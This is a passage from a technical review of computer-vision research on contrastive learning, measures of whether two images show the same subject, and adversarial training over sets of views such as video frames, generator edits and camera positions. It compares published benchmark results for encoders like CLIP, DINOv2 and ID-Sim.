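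They then removed suspected false negatives during training, at first only those whose similarity to the anchor was above 0.99 and later those above 0.7. Accuracy under the same attack rose from 13.7% to 19.3%, without adversarial training or labels. In RoCL, removing suspected false negatives raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 40.8% to 43.1%.

Çağatan and colleagues dispute the general conclusion. Of the encoders they compared with the standard architecture, the most robust was MoCo v3, which uses negatives. DINO doesn't use them and did worse than several others. But the encoders also differ in many other ways, including their extra layers and length of training. Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues changed only how an otherwise identical method treats suspected false negatives, so their results are better evidence that false negatives do some harm. The encoder comparison suggests that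 other design choices can outweigh that harm.

### Class labels as the rule for sameness

When labels are available, they can replace common origin. In supervised contrastive training, which Prannay Khosla and colleagues introduced in 2020, the partners of an anchor i are all the images P(i) in the batch that have its class label:

$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(z_i,z_p)/\tau}}{\sum_{a \ne i} e^{\text{sim}(z_i,z_a)/\tau}}$$

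The denominator sums over every other image in the batch. The loss pulls images of the same class together, and only images of other classes act as negatives.

Labels help somewhat against weak attacks. Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023), in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, found that networks trained contrastively without labels were less robust on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than networks trained with ordinary supervised or supervised contrastive learning, and that adding either label-based loss made them more robust. Without adversarial training, labels make no practical difference at the usual attack radius of 8/255. Kim and colleagues' supervised contrastive network correctly labelled 94.1% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, but 0.1% under attack at that radius.

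The ranking of methods changed with adversarial training. Ghofrani and colleagues got their best results by adversarially training an encoder without labels, then adversarially training the whole network with labels. Supervised contrastive encoders gained little from the second stage, presumably because they had already learned from the labels in the first stage.

Choosing pairs by class label removes false negatives within a class, but some false positives remain because a crop keeps the label of its photograph even if it misses the object. Class labels also make any two images of dogs a positive pair, so training rewards the encoder for discarding whatever distinguishes one dog from another.

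| Pair | Common origin | Class labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two crops showing one dog in one photograph | Positive | Positive |
| A crop of the dog and a crop of the sofa behind it | Positive | Positive |
| Two photographs of one dog | Negative | Positive |
| Photographs of two different dogs | Negative | Positive |

Both rules treat the pairs in the last two rows the same way. Training pushes both pairs apart when positives are defined by common origin and pulls both together when they are defined by class label, so neither rule teaches an encoder to tell a second photograph of the same dog from a photograph of another dog. Teaching that distinction would require pairs labelled by individual subject.

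## How to tell whether two images show the same subject

Labelling whether two photographs show the same subject requires a rule for what counts as the same subject. People would agree on most pairs without a written rule, but a written rule also has to cover awkward cases, including some where the images don't contain enough information to decide.

### Two demands

A measure of subject-level similarity should stay high when only the context changes, such as the background, pose, lighting or distance. It should fall when a different subject replaces the first, even if the two look very much alike. *ID-Sim* (Chae, Kolkin and colleagues, 2026) calls this combination "selective sensitivity".

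Either demand is easy to meet alone. A measure that gives every pair the top score ignores all context, and one that gives it only to identical files reacts to every visible change of subject. Together the demands amount to a condition on distances. For a photograph x, any other photograph $x^+$ of the same subject and any photograph $x^-$ of a different one,

$$d(x, x^+) < d(x, x^-)$$

In *Are These the Same Apple?*, Kotar, Tian and colleagues (2023) pursue this aim for everyday objects. The aim is the alignment condition of Tramèr and colleagues, applied to subjects instead of labels. A distance that always met it could therefore identify every individual from one example photograph of each. Existing measures meet it only for some images, and their scores depend heavily on which images a test includes.

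### Mugs, repairs, crowded scenes and hidden marks

Two mugs from the same factory may have no visible difference. If a subject is an individual object, photographs of the two mugs show different subjects. But the photographs could match in every pixel, and no function of the pixels can distinguish identical images. Chae and colleagues avoid this problem by defining an object's "visual identity" as its set of intrinsic visual properties, such as shape, texture and colour, and counting objects with the same visual identity as the same instance. Under this definition, two factory-identical screwdrivers are one instance. This makes it possible to answer the question from images, but a measure based on it cannot determine whether a photograph shows your mug or an identical one. If one mug has a visible chip, both definitions treat the mugs as different subjects.

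They also differ on repairs. If someone breaks the handle off a blue mug and glues on a white one, the owner will probably still call it the same mug. By visual identity it is a different instance, and Chae and colleagues say the same of a repainted chair and a kitten that has grown into a cat. A caterpillar and the butterfly it becomes would also be two instances, though they are one animal. The owner relies on the mug's history, which a photograph does not record. A definition based on appearance also has to allow for some wear. Chae and colleagues treat "significant" changes over time as changes of identity, which does not settle how much change is significant, and they acknowledge that some uses would need to ignore ageing or accessories.

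A scene with several subjects causes a logical difficulty. Let photograph P show one dog, Q another dog, and R both dogs together. P and R share a subject, and so do R and Q, but P and Q do not. If a distance is zero whenever two images share a subject, the triangle inequality gives

$$d(P,Q) \le d(P,R) + d(R,Q) = 0$$

so P and Q would have to count as the same too. The way out is to specify which subject is meant, by an outline or a text description. ID-Sim, the measure that Chae and colleagues built, does not choose a subject by itself. In one of their examples, a photograph contains two shirts, and the parts of the image that ID-Sim rates as similar to a query change with the shirt in the query. So the measure may well work in crowded scenes once someone has picked the subject.

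The last case is a view that hides the distinguishing mark. Two white mugs differ only in a crack on the back of one, and a photograph shows one of them from the front. If both mugs are equally likely, the correct answer is a probability of one half for each. A distance has no separate value for "cannot tell", so a threshold will still give a yes or a no.

Researchers have made opposite choices about whether to use pairs of images that show opposite sides of a subject. Chae and colleagues removed most wild animals from their training data, partly because some pairs showed opposite sides of the same animal, according to the supplement to *ID-Sim*. In *NearID*, Cvejic, Abdal and colleagues (2026) count front and back views of an object as a positive pair. Training on such a pair can teach an encoder to rely on features the two sides share. But if the sides share nothing distinctive, it also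 rewards the encoder for matching things that merely look alike.

### Lookalikes on the original background

Widely used encoders also fail on pairs where the answer is clear. For their test, Cvejic and colleagues took pictures of 500 objects, each on two or three backgrounds. Image generators then replaced the object in each picture with a similar but distinct one and left the background unchanged.

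Let $p_i$ and $p_j$ be two pictures of one object on backgrounds i and j, let $n_i$ be the lookalike on background i, and let s be cosine similarity. The margin is

$$\delta_{i \to j} = s(p_i, p_j) - s(p_i, n_i)$$

The margin is positive if the encoder rates the same object on a new background as more similar than a different object on the old one. Suppose a mug on a kitchen table scores 0.62 against the same mug on a lawn and 0.71 against another mug on the table. The margin is 0.62 − 0.71 = −0.09, so the comparison fails. An object with two pictures gives two comparisons, one with each picture as the reference, and an object with three pictures gives six. The sample success rate counts an object only if all its comparisons succeed, while pairwise accuracy counts every comparison separately.

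| Model | Sample success rate | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 10.3% | 20.9% |
| DINOv2 | 20.4% | 34.6% |
| SigLIP 2 | 30.7% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-VL, 30 billion parameters | 49.7% | 69.2% |

SigLIP 2 is a newer encoder trained with images and text, and Qwen3-VL is a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in words. The sample success rate is strict because the whole object counts as a failure if even one of six results is wrong. Pairwise accuracy is easier to interpret because random answers would score 50%. CLIP and DINOv2 score well below that, so for them the shared background usually outweighs the shared object.

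Real photographs give the same result. Kotar and colleagues built a dataset called CUTE from 180 objects in 50 categories, such as apples, forks and screwdrivers. They photographed each object in a studio from 24 angles under each of four kinds of lighting, and then in four everyday places, for a total of 100 photographs per object and 18,000 in all. For the "in-the-wild" test, they used the four everyday photographs of each of two objects from the same category. Each photograph served in turn as the query, and the measure ranked the other seven by their similarity to it. Three of the seven show the same object as the query, so a random choice is correct 43% of the time.

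| Measure | Right object first | After removing the background |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 49.1% | – |
| CLIP | 13.3% | 59.5% |
| DreamSim | 11.8% | 47.0% |
| DINOv2 | 47.3% | 69.0% |

CLIP and DreamSim did far worse than guessing because they usually chose the other apple in the same place. Removing the background with a standard segmentation program raised scores substantially, but even the best score in the table leaves almost a third of the queries wrong. Background removal also lowered CLIP's score for objects turned on the studio turntable from 98.2% to 94.7%, possibly because the removal was imperfect.

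Chae and colleagues later made a "hard" version of the CUTE test, in which the two candidates share a scene and the query comes from a different scene where possible. The background then favours neither candidate. CLIP picked the right object 68.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so much of its failure in the earlier test came from the lookalike's background. But CLIP was still only modestly able to tell two similar objects apart.

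People are much better at this than DINOv2. Kotar and colleagues used an existing set of puzzles in which people pick the odd one out of four pictures. When the objects were unfamiliar and very similar, people were right 80% of the time and DINOv2 was right 32% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

### How much of the frame the subject fills

Stepping back from an object changes the context without much changing what the background contains. Meivar, Kedem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Resolution*, isolated this effect by rendering 3,021 computer models of objects from five distances, always from the same angle and against plain grey. They used twelve encoders to search for each object among more than 15,000 of these images, which included other objects seen from the same distance as in the query. When the camera was 3.3 times as far away in one image as in the other,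 the best encoder ranked the right object first only 12.6% of the time.

A distant object covers fewer pixels, so lost detail might explain the failure. To test this, Meivar and colleagues cropped both images to the object and enlarged the crops to the same size. The distant object was still blurrier, but it now filled the frame. When the search included only images from one distance, cropping reduced DINOv3's average error rate from 21.5% to 4.0%. For nine of the twelve encoders, the object's share of the frame explained at least 80% of the failures. CLIP and SigLIP 2 were more sensitive to lost detail.

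A further experiment pasted the same crop, 256 pixels on its longer side, onto grey canvases from 256 to 1,536 pixels wide, so the object's pixels stayed exactly the same. As the object's share of the frame fell from all of it to one thirty-sixth, DINOv3's similarity between the object and itself fell to 0.77, with no lookalike, clutter or blur involved.

The grey backgrounds make the cause clear but are unlike ordinary photographs, so Meivar and colleagues also searched ILIAS, a real collection of 100 million images. A second comparison using crops around likely objects raised the search score from 29.2 to 42.0 out of 100. Cropping also removes clutter, so object size may not account for the whole gain. They also trained DINOv3 further to reduce its sensitivity to object size, which suggests that this sensitivity is not a fixed limit of such encoders.

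### Bronze dwarfs in Wrocław

Encoders look much better in *Which Dwarf Is This?* (Kargın, 2026). The Polish city of Wrocław has hundreds of small bronze dwarf statues, many made in series that share one style. Kargın collected 1,691 photographs of 306 statues and used each photograph to search the others. DINOv3 ranked the right statue first for 94.4% of the photographs, DINOv2 for 93.1% and CLIP for 82.9%.

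These figures are compatible with DINOv2's 20.4% in the NearID test because the tasks differ so much. Kargın ranks a statue by its best-matching photograph, so one similar view is enough. Such a view often exists because a single photographer took several pictures of the same statue. Two of the 122 photographers supplied two thirds of the collection. With the other pictures by the query's photographer excluded, accuracy was 81.8% for DINOv2 and 54.1% for CLIP on the statues that could still be tested. Most of DINOv2's loss came from having fewer photographs to match. The loss specifically from excluding the same photographer's pictures was 2.6 points for DINOv2 and 13.2 for CLIP.

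Only 13.8% of DINOv2's errors were confusions between lookalike statues, and statues with lookalikes had about the same error rate as the rest. Other errors came from photographs in which the statue is tiny, or from labels that overlap because a group and one of its members count as separate statues. Near-identical statues still caused the most frequent individual confusions. Three groups of pillar dwarfs from one series stand on three streets, and in one search DINOv2 ranked the right group first by a difference in the third decimal place. A shift like the one Meivar and colleagues measured for DINOv3, from 1 to 0.77, would be far larger than that margin.

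Ranking a collection by similarity always puts some statue first, even when the right one is missing, so deciding whether two images show the same subject also requires a threshold. Kargın set one that accepted 90% of the queries whose statue was in the collection. With DINOv2, the same threshold also accepted 38.3% of the queries whose statue was missing. Using the gap between the scores of the best and second-best statues instead of the best score lowered this to 19.6%, and the rate with DINOv3 was 7.7%. This method needs other candidates for comparison, so it can't be used with a measure that compares only two images.

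### Animals whose appearance misleads

Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, built a test that shows a vision-language model two photographs of animals, such as leopards, hyenas or whale sharks, and asks whether they show the same individual. Judging by resemblance leads to the wrong answer in this test, which is part of Bio-VQA, a collection of questions about pictures of living things.

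The distance between two photographs' DINOv2 embeddings determines how hard the pair is. An easy pair shows either the same animal in photographs whose embeddings are close together or different animals in photographs whose embeddings are far apart. A hard pair shows either the same animal with embeddings as far apart as possible or different animals with embeddings close together. Both photographs in a pair are taken from the same general viewpoint, which should exclude most pairs of opposite flanks.

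Rayeed and colleagues score the answers with a measure from signal detection theory:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The score d′ is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of same-animal pairs that the model labels "same", F is the share of different-animal pairs that it labels "same", and z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A model that cannot tell the two kinds of pair apart scores 0, however often it answers "same". If H is 60% and F is 80%, d′ is 0.25 − 0.84 = −0.59, so the model is more likely to answer "same" when the animals differ.

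On the hard pairs, 17 of 18 models scored below zero, from −0.93 to −0.09. MegaDescriptor, a model built to recognise individual animals, scored −0.97 on zebras. On random pairs, the 18 models were right 55.8% of the time on average, and the best was right 63.6% of the time.

A model without any useful information would score about zero, so a score below zero on pairs selected to mislead shows what the model's answers depend on. It does not measure how often the model errs in practice. The models tested were all openly available, had at most 38 billion parameters, and had to answer without reasoning first. No one measured how well people do on the hard pairs, so some may be impossible to judge from the photographs.

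### Training with lookalikes in between

If encoders fail because nothing in their training separated a subject from its surroundings, training on image pairs that separate the two should help. Cvejic and colleagues collected 45,215 pictures of 19,386 objects and used four image generators to produce 316,505 lookalikes on the same backgrounds. They left SigLIP 2 unchanged and trained only a final component that combines the encoder's information about different parts of the image into one embedding. This component has 3.6% of the parameters.

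Their loss is meant to produce a ranking in which the same object comes first, the lookalike second and a random other object last. The first part is a contrastive loss that includes lookalikes among the negatives. For an anchor a, another picture g of the same object, the lookalikes $r_k$ and the set G of all positive pictures in the batch (g among them), it is

$$L_{\text{disc}} = -\log \frac{e^{s(a,g)/\tau}}{\sum_{g' \in G} e^{s(a,g')/\tau} + \sum_k e^{s(a,r_k)/\tau}}$$

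This part alone would push a lookalike as far away as possible, so that another blue mug might end up no closer than a bicycle. The second part keeps each lookalike closer than the random objects b in the batch:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \log\Big(1 + e^{\,m - s(a,r_k)/\tau}\Big), \qquad m = \log \sum_{b} e^{s(a,b)/\tau}$$

Here m behaves like a smooth maximum over the random objects. The total loss is $L_{\text{disc}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{rank}}$, averaged over the pictures, with τ = 0.07.

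Suppose the anchor has a similarity of 0.8 to another picture of the same object and 0.1 to a single random object. If its similarity to the lookalike is 0.7, the total loss is about 0.21, nearly all from the first part. If that similarity is 0.1, the same as for the random object, the loss is about 0.35, nearly all from the second part. At 0.4, in between, the loss is only 0.01.

The next table compares ways of training the component on the same data. The part-level test uses pictures from the Mind the Glitch dataset in which only one part of an object differs. The last column is the correlation with people's ratings of how well generated pictures preserve a subject.

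| Training | NearID test | Part-level test | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 0.0% | 0.516 |
| Ordinary contrastive loss | 61.0% | 8.0% | 0.555 |
| Lookalikes as ordinary negatives | 99.6% | 64.0% | 0.251 |
| NearID loss | 99.2% | 35.0% | 0.545 |

Adding lookalikes to the negatives is enough to solve the NearID test. The ranking term does not improve that result, but it prevents most of the loss of agreement with people. However, the version without it detected almost twice as many of the part-level changes. The two demands on a subject measure therefore conflict with a third aim, grading different subjects by how alike they look. Whether that grading matters depends on how the measure is used.

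The 35.0% is also weak because the network failed on most of the edited parts even though its training included other examples from Mind the Glitch, repeated four times so that they would appear often enough. The second demand concerns small changes of identity like these, such as a changed handle or a missing button. So 99.2% means that the network can usually reject a different object on a familiar background, which is easier than detecting any change of identity.

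### Ten thousand triplets

Chae and colleagues used fewer images but a wider range of them. They trained ID-Sim on 10,000 triplets, each with an anchor, another picture of the same instance and a picture of a different one. The triplets come in three equal groups:

- In the first group all the pictures are real. They show landmarks, clothes, household objects, printed items, artworks, dogs and cats, and the negative is usually the most similar picture of another instance.
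- In the second group the anchor or the positive, or both, come from video frames in which an image editor has replaced the background and the lighting.
- In the third group the negative is a picture in which an image generator has redrawn part of the object and left the background alone.

Cleaning the real data helped more than adding edited pictures. Some source collections put differently coloured versions of a product, or all views of a whole city, under one label. Removing such cases and rebalancing the rest raised the validation score from 0.75 to 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding edited positives then raised it to 0.94, and adding edited negatives raised it to 0.97. The rule for what counts as the same subject therefore affects the result through the labels, before anyone chooses a loss.

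ID-Sim starts from DINOv3, most of which stays fixed during training, and uses two contrastive losses. One compares embeddings of whole images, and the other compares embeddings of small patches. To compare patches, Chae and colleagues use an approximate Wasserstein distance, applied to patches rather than pixel brightness. This lets a patch match one at another position, which is necessary because a handle on the left of one picture may be on the right of another.

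People recruited online judged whether each of 2,000 pairs of generated pictures showed the same instance, so that the measure could be evaluated against human judgement. Seven extra pairs had known answers, and anyone who got one of these wrong was excluded. Each pair received three to nine votes. The voters were unanimous on 1,095 pairs and disagreed on the other 905, even though they had all read the same definition of an instance. A pair counted as "same" only if about 80% of its voters called it the same. At least 211 pairs that a majority called the same are therefore labelled "different".

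The table gives results on this collection, called Subjects2k, and on two sets of real photographs. One of those sets, PODS, contains household objects in varied scenes. For PODS and Subjects2k, the figures are average precision on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure | CUTE, hard version | PODS | Subjects2k |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 62.5% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| CLIP | 68.7% | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| DreamSim | 73.4% | 0.32 | 0.29 |
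| DINOv3 | 81.3% | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| ID-Sim | 85.6% | 0.77 | 0.41 |

ID-Sim did better than the other measures in 48 of 49 comparisons across seven datasets. DreamSim did better in the remaining one, which used people's graded ratings of generated pictures. The large gain on PODS shows that ID-Sim handles changes of context much better than its starting point did. The highest achievable score on Subjects2k is lower because its voters disagreed so often, but ID-Sim's 0.41 is still not far above the 0.24 expected from a random ranking, so detecting fine differences in identity remains a largely unsolved problem.

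In a separate test, Chae and colleagues gradually changed the identity of 100 objects, together with the background, viewpoint or lighting. ID-Sim was most sensitive to the identity changes. It was slightly more sensitive to lighting than DINOv3, which the researchers explain as a trade-off for detecting small differences in colour.

### What generated pictures can test

An image generator can put a different mug on exactly the same table, which is nearly impossible to do with photography. But a generator redrew part of every lookalike in the NearID test and none of the matching views, so an encoder could score well by detecting traces of the redrawing without recognizing the object. Cvejic and colleagues left three of the test's seven generator settings out of training, and often blacked out the background so that the edges of the redrawn area would not reveal the change. These precautions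 make it unlikely that the encoder relies on traces specific to one generator, but the settings may share other traces. The improvement on people's ratings, from 0.516 to 0.545, is too small to show whether the encoder relies on those.

Chae and colleagues dealt with the problem more directly. Whenever the negative was a redrawn picture, they also ran the anchor and the positive lightly through a generator, so that all three would carry similar traces. Their best evidence, though, is the improvement on real photographs, which have no such traces.

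Generated positives can go wrong in the opposite way. The image editor was instructed to leave the object unchanged, but editors do not always do so. If the editor alters a label or a seam while replacing the background, the encoder learns to ignore that alteration. Results in the supplement to *ID-Sim* suggest that the mix of training data matters. When real photographs made up 70% of the training data, accuracy on real validation photographs was 89.1%, compared with 87.2% for an equal three-way mix. On edited pictures of five generated objects, the equal mix did better, scoring 0.97 compared with 0.95. The differences are small, but a developer who tuned the mix on generated pictures alone would have chosen the worse mix for photographs.

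The tests of NearID and ID-Sim also include no adversarial attacks, although both measures start from large encoders, and small pixel changes have fooled similar encoders.

### One number for many kinds of likeness

A more general objection is that "how similar are these images?" has no single answer. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) compare a picture of a cow statue with four other pictures. One matches its colour, another its pose, a third the ground and a fourth the pattern. People cannot easily say which is most similar overall, but they can once someone names the aspect to compare.

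Wang and colleagues collected about a million judgements on 24,342 sets of three generated images, covering more than 250,000 combinations of images and aspects such as "lighting" or "pose". Five people saw each set with an aspect and chose the image that differed most in that respect. Wang and colleagues then trained TPIPS, a vision-language model that takes two images and a text naming an aspect and returns how similar the images are in that aspect.

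The score is the chance that a randomly chosen person agrees with the model's choice. Two randomly chosen people agreed with each other 67.5% of the time, and guessing scores 33.3%. DreamSim, which gives the same answer whatever the aspect, scored 50.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a large Google model, scored 58.4%. TPIPS came within 2.8 points of the human figure. A model can beat the human figure by picking the majority's choice. If four in five people choose one picture and the rest choose another, two random people agree 68% of the time, but a model that picks the majority's choice scores 80%.

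The subject still affected TPIPS scores when the text specified a different aspect to compare. When the text specified the number of objects, TPIPS still rated two ducks as more similar to another two ducks than to two objects of a different kind.

Nguyen, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Visual Similarity*, describe a likeness between pictures that doesn't depend on shared appearance. A row of matches at successive stages of burning resembles a row of bananas at successive stages of ripening, because both show a thing changing over time. To train a model to recognize this likeness, they selected about 114,000 pictures and captioned each without naming the objects, as in "transformation of {subject} over time". The model learns to give pictures similar embeddings if their captions are similar. Existing measures were mediocre at finding such matches. On a scale from 0 to 10, GPT-4o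 rated the pictures retrieved by LPIPS 4.56, those by DINO 5.14 and those by CLIP 5.91.

If a third picture shows the same matches lying unburnt in a box, the picture of the burning matches is closer to it in subject but closer to the picture of the bananas in the relation it shows, so no single distance can give both rankings.

The objection rules out a universal measure, but not one with a single stated purpose. Subject-level similarity is narrower than overall likeness, and training needs only one rule for sameness at a time. A text description would still help in some awkward cases, for example by specifying the shirt on the left or saying that a new coat of paint does not count. It could not distinguish two identical mugs or reveal a crack on a side missing from the photo.

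## Training on sets of images of the same subject

Adversarial training has to find new images that the network misclassifies, while a measure of subject-level similarity only scores pairs of photographs that already exist. This search is easy among images within a fixed pixel distance of the original. It would be much harder among all the images that the measure scores as showing the same subject. That set may include photographs of a dog from the front and from behind, but nearly all the images between them in pixel space are blends that no camera would produce. Small pixel changes also cause errors in learned distances, so the search would probably find noise that the measure scores wrongly before it found a view of the dog from the other side.

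One way around this is to use a function g that produces images, and to search over its settings z instead of over pixels:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{z \in Z} L(\theta, g(x,z), y)\Big]$$

Here Z is the set of permitted settings z. Depending on the method, z is a video frame number, a short code for a generative model, a change to a generator's internal values, or a camera position.

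### Neighbouring video frames

Videos provide many images of one subject without a generator. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) took one frame from each of several thousand videos, along with the ten frames before and after it. Four trained reviewers compared each neighbour with the original frame. They rejected pairs with a wrong label or a clear change of position, background or blur, and pairs in which only one frame showed a distinctive feature, such as a dog's face. They kept 57,897 of 71,660 pairs, so about one pair in five failed this strict test of similarity, even though the frames in each pair were only up to about 0.3 seconds apart.

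Most of the resulting sets have about 20 neighbours, so finding the worst image only requires running the network on all of them. In one of the two collections, an ordinary ResNet-50 labelled 67.5% of the original frames correctly, but only 52.5% when it was scored on the worst frame in each set. The review reduced this gap by less than two percentage points for a stronger network, which suggests that unreviewed frames explain little of it.

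Further training on video frames raised the two figures to 80.8% and 65.7%, which left the gap at 15 points. In the other collection, the same kind of training narrowed the gap from 13.2 to 9.4 points. This training did not select the worst frame of each set, so the results don't show what adversarial training on the sets would achieve. A network trained against L-infinity attacks had a gap of 13.5 points in the first collection, but it labelled only 54.3% of the original frames correctly.

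### Sets learned from pairs of images

Wong and Kolter learn the set from pairs of images in which one is an altered version of the other. They use a conditional variational autoencoder, which works as follows:

1. One network receives an image x and its altered version, and compresses the alteration into a short code z.
2. Another network, the decoder g, receives x and z and reconstructs the altered version.
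3. A penalty keeps the codes close to a distribution that can be predicted from x alone, so that new codes drawn from this distribution give plausible alterations.
4. After training, the perturbation set is $S(x) = \{g(z,x) : \|z\|_2 \le \epsilon\}$, with z measured relative to that distribution.

This set is also a ball, but of codes instead of pixels. PGD and its simple projection therefore still work, as does randomized smoothing.

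Wong and Kolter say that a learned set should contain a close match for every real alteration, and that real alterations should be probable when one draws codes at random. They prove that a well-trained autoencoder has both properties. However, neither property excludes wrong images. A set containing every possible image would satisfy the first. The second could still hold well if one code in a thousand produced a different object, but an adversarial search might find that code.

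They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with twelve kinds of blur, weather and digital corruption. The table shows accuracy on unaltered images, on ordinary corrupted images, and on the worst images found in the learned set at two radii. The smaller radius includes the codes of half the real corruptions, and the larger includes three quarters.

| Training | Unaltered | Corrupted | Worst, radius 3.9 | Worst, radius 10.2 |
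|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| L-infinity | 89.7% | 71.2% | 50.7% | 23.6% |
| Real corrupted images | 90.6% | 87.7% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Random images from the learned set | 94.5% | 90.5% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Worst images from the learned set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

The last two columns favour the networks trained on the learned set, because the attack uses the same set. The "Corrupted" column does not have this problem, and there too the networks trained on the learned set did better than those trained on the real corrupted images it came from.

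A second experiment is closer to subject-level training, because each pair showed one scene under different lighting. The dataset had a thousand scenes, each under 25 kinds of lighting, and the task was to label the material in each part of the image. Under the worst lighting at the largest radius, adversarial training reached 35.4% accuracy, compared with 27.1% for training on the real photographs. Under ordinary lighting changes, adversarial training was less accurate, at 41.7% compared with 45.2%.

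One could also train the autoencoder on photographs of the same dog taken from different sides. But a front view does not determine what the dog looks like from behind, so the decoder would have to fill in the missing side, and many of its outputs would show a different dog.

### Changes inside an image generator

Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Distributional Robustness*, need no pairs. They use BigGAN, a network that turns random numbers and a class name into a picture through a series of layers. Early layers mostly determine objects and layout, and later ones determine texture and edges. The method adds a change $p_i$ to the output of each layer $g_i$:

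$$g_i'(a) = g_i(a) + \sigma_i \odot p_i$$

where a is the output of the previous layer and $\sigma_i$ is how much each activation usually varies. The search follows gradients towards a wrong label chosen in advance, and gradually relaxes a limit on the total size of the changes until the classifier gives that label. In one example, the answer changed from "volcano" to "goldfish" when the sky darkened, lava erupted and the slope became flatter.

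Dunn and colleagues excluded pictures that no longer showed their original class, as judged by a person who did not know the purpose of the study. The table gives the average size of the change that produced a wrong label, so larger numbers mean more robustness.

| Classifier | First six layers | Middle six | Last six |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| EfficientNet, ordinary | 97 | 22 | 24 |
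| ResNet-50, L2 training | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity training | 29 | 22 | 102 |

Pixel-based adversarial training made ResNet-50 more than ten times as robust to fine changes. But it made the network less robust to coarse changes, which alter shapes and layout. Coarse changes about a third as large as before were enough to fool it. Dunn and colleagues suggest that pixel training stops a network from relying on texture, so it relies more on large-scale features, some of which are also unreliable.

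The robust networks labelled only 55% to 58% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76% for the ordinary ResNet-50, so part of the difference may arise because they are weaker classifiers overall. On MNIST, pixel training neither helped nor harmed robustness to coarse changes. Even so, the ImageNet result is a reason not to assume that a network robust to pixel changes will also handle larger changes of context better.

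Dunn and colleagues used the method to test classifiers, not to train them. A search took about a minute per picture, so a single pass through 50,000 pictures would take nearly five weeks on one processor.

### Camera positions around an object

The most literal same-subject set shows one object from many camera positions. *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) starts from about 100 pictures of an object and uses them to train a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that predicts the colour and density at each point in space. The NeRF can then render the object from new positions. Three numbers describe the camera's rotation and three describe its position. Dong and colleagues limit the range of each number so that people can still recognise the object.

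The attack looks for a whole distribution p(v) of bad camera positions v:

$$\max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{v \sim p}\big[L(f(R(v)), y)\big] + \lambda H(p)$$

R(v) is the rendered image, and the entropy H(p) rewards a wide spread of positions, which matters because nobody can hold a real camera in exactly the computed position. Computing gradients through the renderer for one image of 400 by 400 pixels would take over 300 gigabytes of memory, so the search instead renders images from random positions near the current estimate and moves towards those with a high loss.

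On 100 computer models of objects, ResNet-50 labelled 80.7% of ordinary views correctly. At the position the search found, it mislabelled the NeRF's image for 98% of the objects and the real image for 91%. The lower error rate on real images suggests that flaws in the reconstruction cause a few of the errors. The attack also worked on seven of eight physical objects that Dong and colleagues filmed with a phone, including a school bus that the network labelled a harmonica. It never worked on the eighth object, an orange, which looks much the same from every side.

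*Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar search for training. Because the loss can have several separate peaks, the search describes the high-loss positions with 15 clusters instead of one. To save time, it updates the positions for only one object per class in each pass through the data. The model tends to fail on objects of the same class, such as sofas, from similar angles, so training also uses positions found for other objects in the class.

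Training used nine objects from each of 100 classes, and testing used a tenth object from each class. "Worst views" is accuracy at the positions found by the paper's own search. ViT-B/16 is a classifier with a newer architecture.

| Training | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, worst views | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, worst views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6% | 9.0% | 92.9% | 29.1% |
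| Random views added | 85.8% | 33.5% | 92.8% | 67.3% |
| Worst views added | 85.7% | 59.6% | 92.6% | 83.1% |

Accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed, whereas adversarial training on pixel balls usually lowers it. The benefit was much smaller on real images than on rendered ones. On frames from videos of real objects, ResNet-50's accuracy rose by 0.5 points for shoes and 5.5 for cameras. On ObjectNet, which has photographs with unusual viewpoints and backgrounds, it rose from 35.9% to 37.4%. One would expect smaller gains on these images because they were not selected to be the worst views, but the results also show that success on rendered objects carries over only partly. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), an extended version of the work, adds a method for certifying robustness to changes of viewpoint.

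Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024) report in *Omniview-Tuning* that training ResNet-50 this way on 1,000 objects takes about 400 hours on a graphics processor. Their newer method uses a stored collection of 4.6 million captioned images of about 95,000 objects instead of rendering images during training. For each object, it finds the views whose embeddings are extreme outliers and pulls those embeddings towards the rest. Average accuracy on tests with unusual viewpoints rose by 8.9 to 10.2 points for three sizes of CLIP, but accuracy on other kinds of unusual images, such as sketches, fell by 0.2 to 2.6 points.

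### What a same-subject set has to do

A set of images of the same subject must meet five requirements for a network to learn the right thing from the set's worst images. The table lists these requirements and compares the four kinds of set.

| Requirement | Video frames | Learned from pairs | Generator changes | Camera positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It covers real variation | Under a second of motion | Whatever the pairs contain | Whatever the generator can draw | Viewpoint only |
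| Its members show the subject | Yes, after human review | Not guaranteed | Often only the same class | Yes, if the reconstruction is good |
| The search finds bad cases | Yes, by trying every frame | Usually, with gradients | Usually, but slowly | Usually, by sampling |
| The distance resists the search | No distance involved | Untested for subjects | Untested for subjects | Little room to cheat |
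| The label carries over | Reviewers checked | Assumed | One person checked | Assumed |

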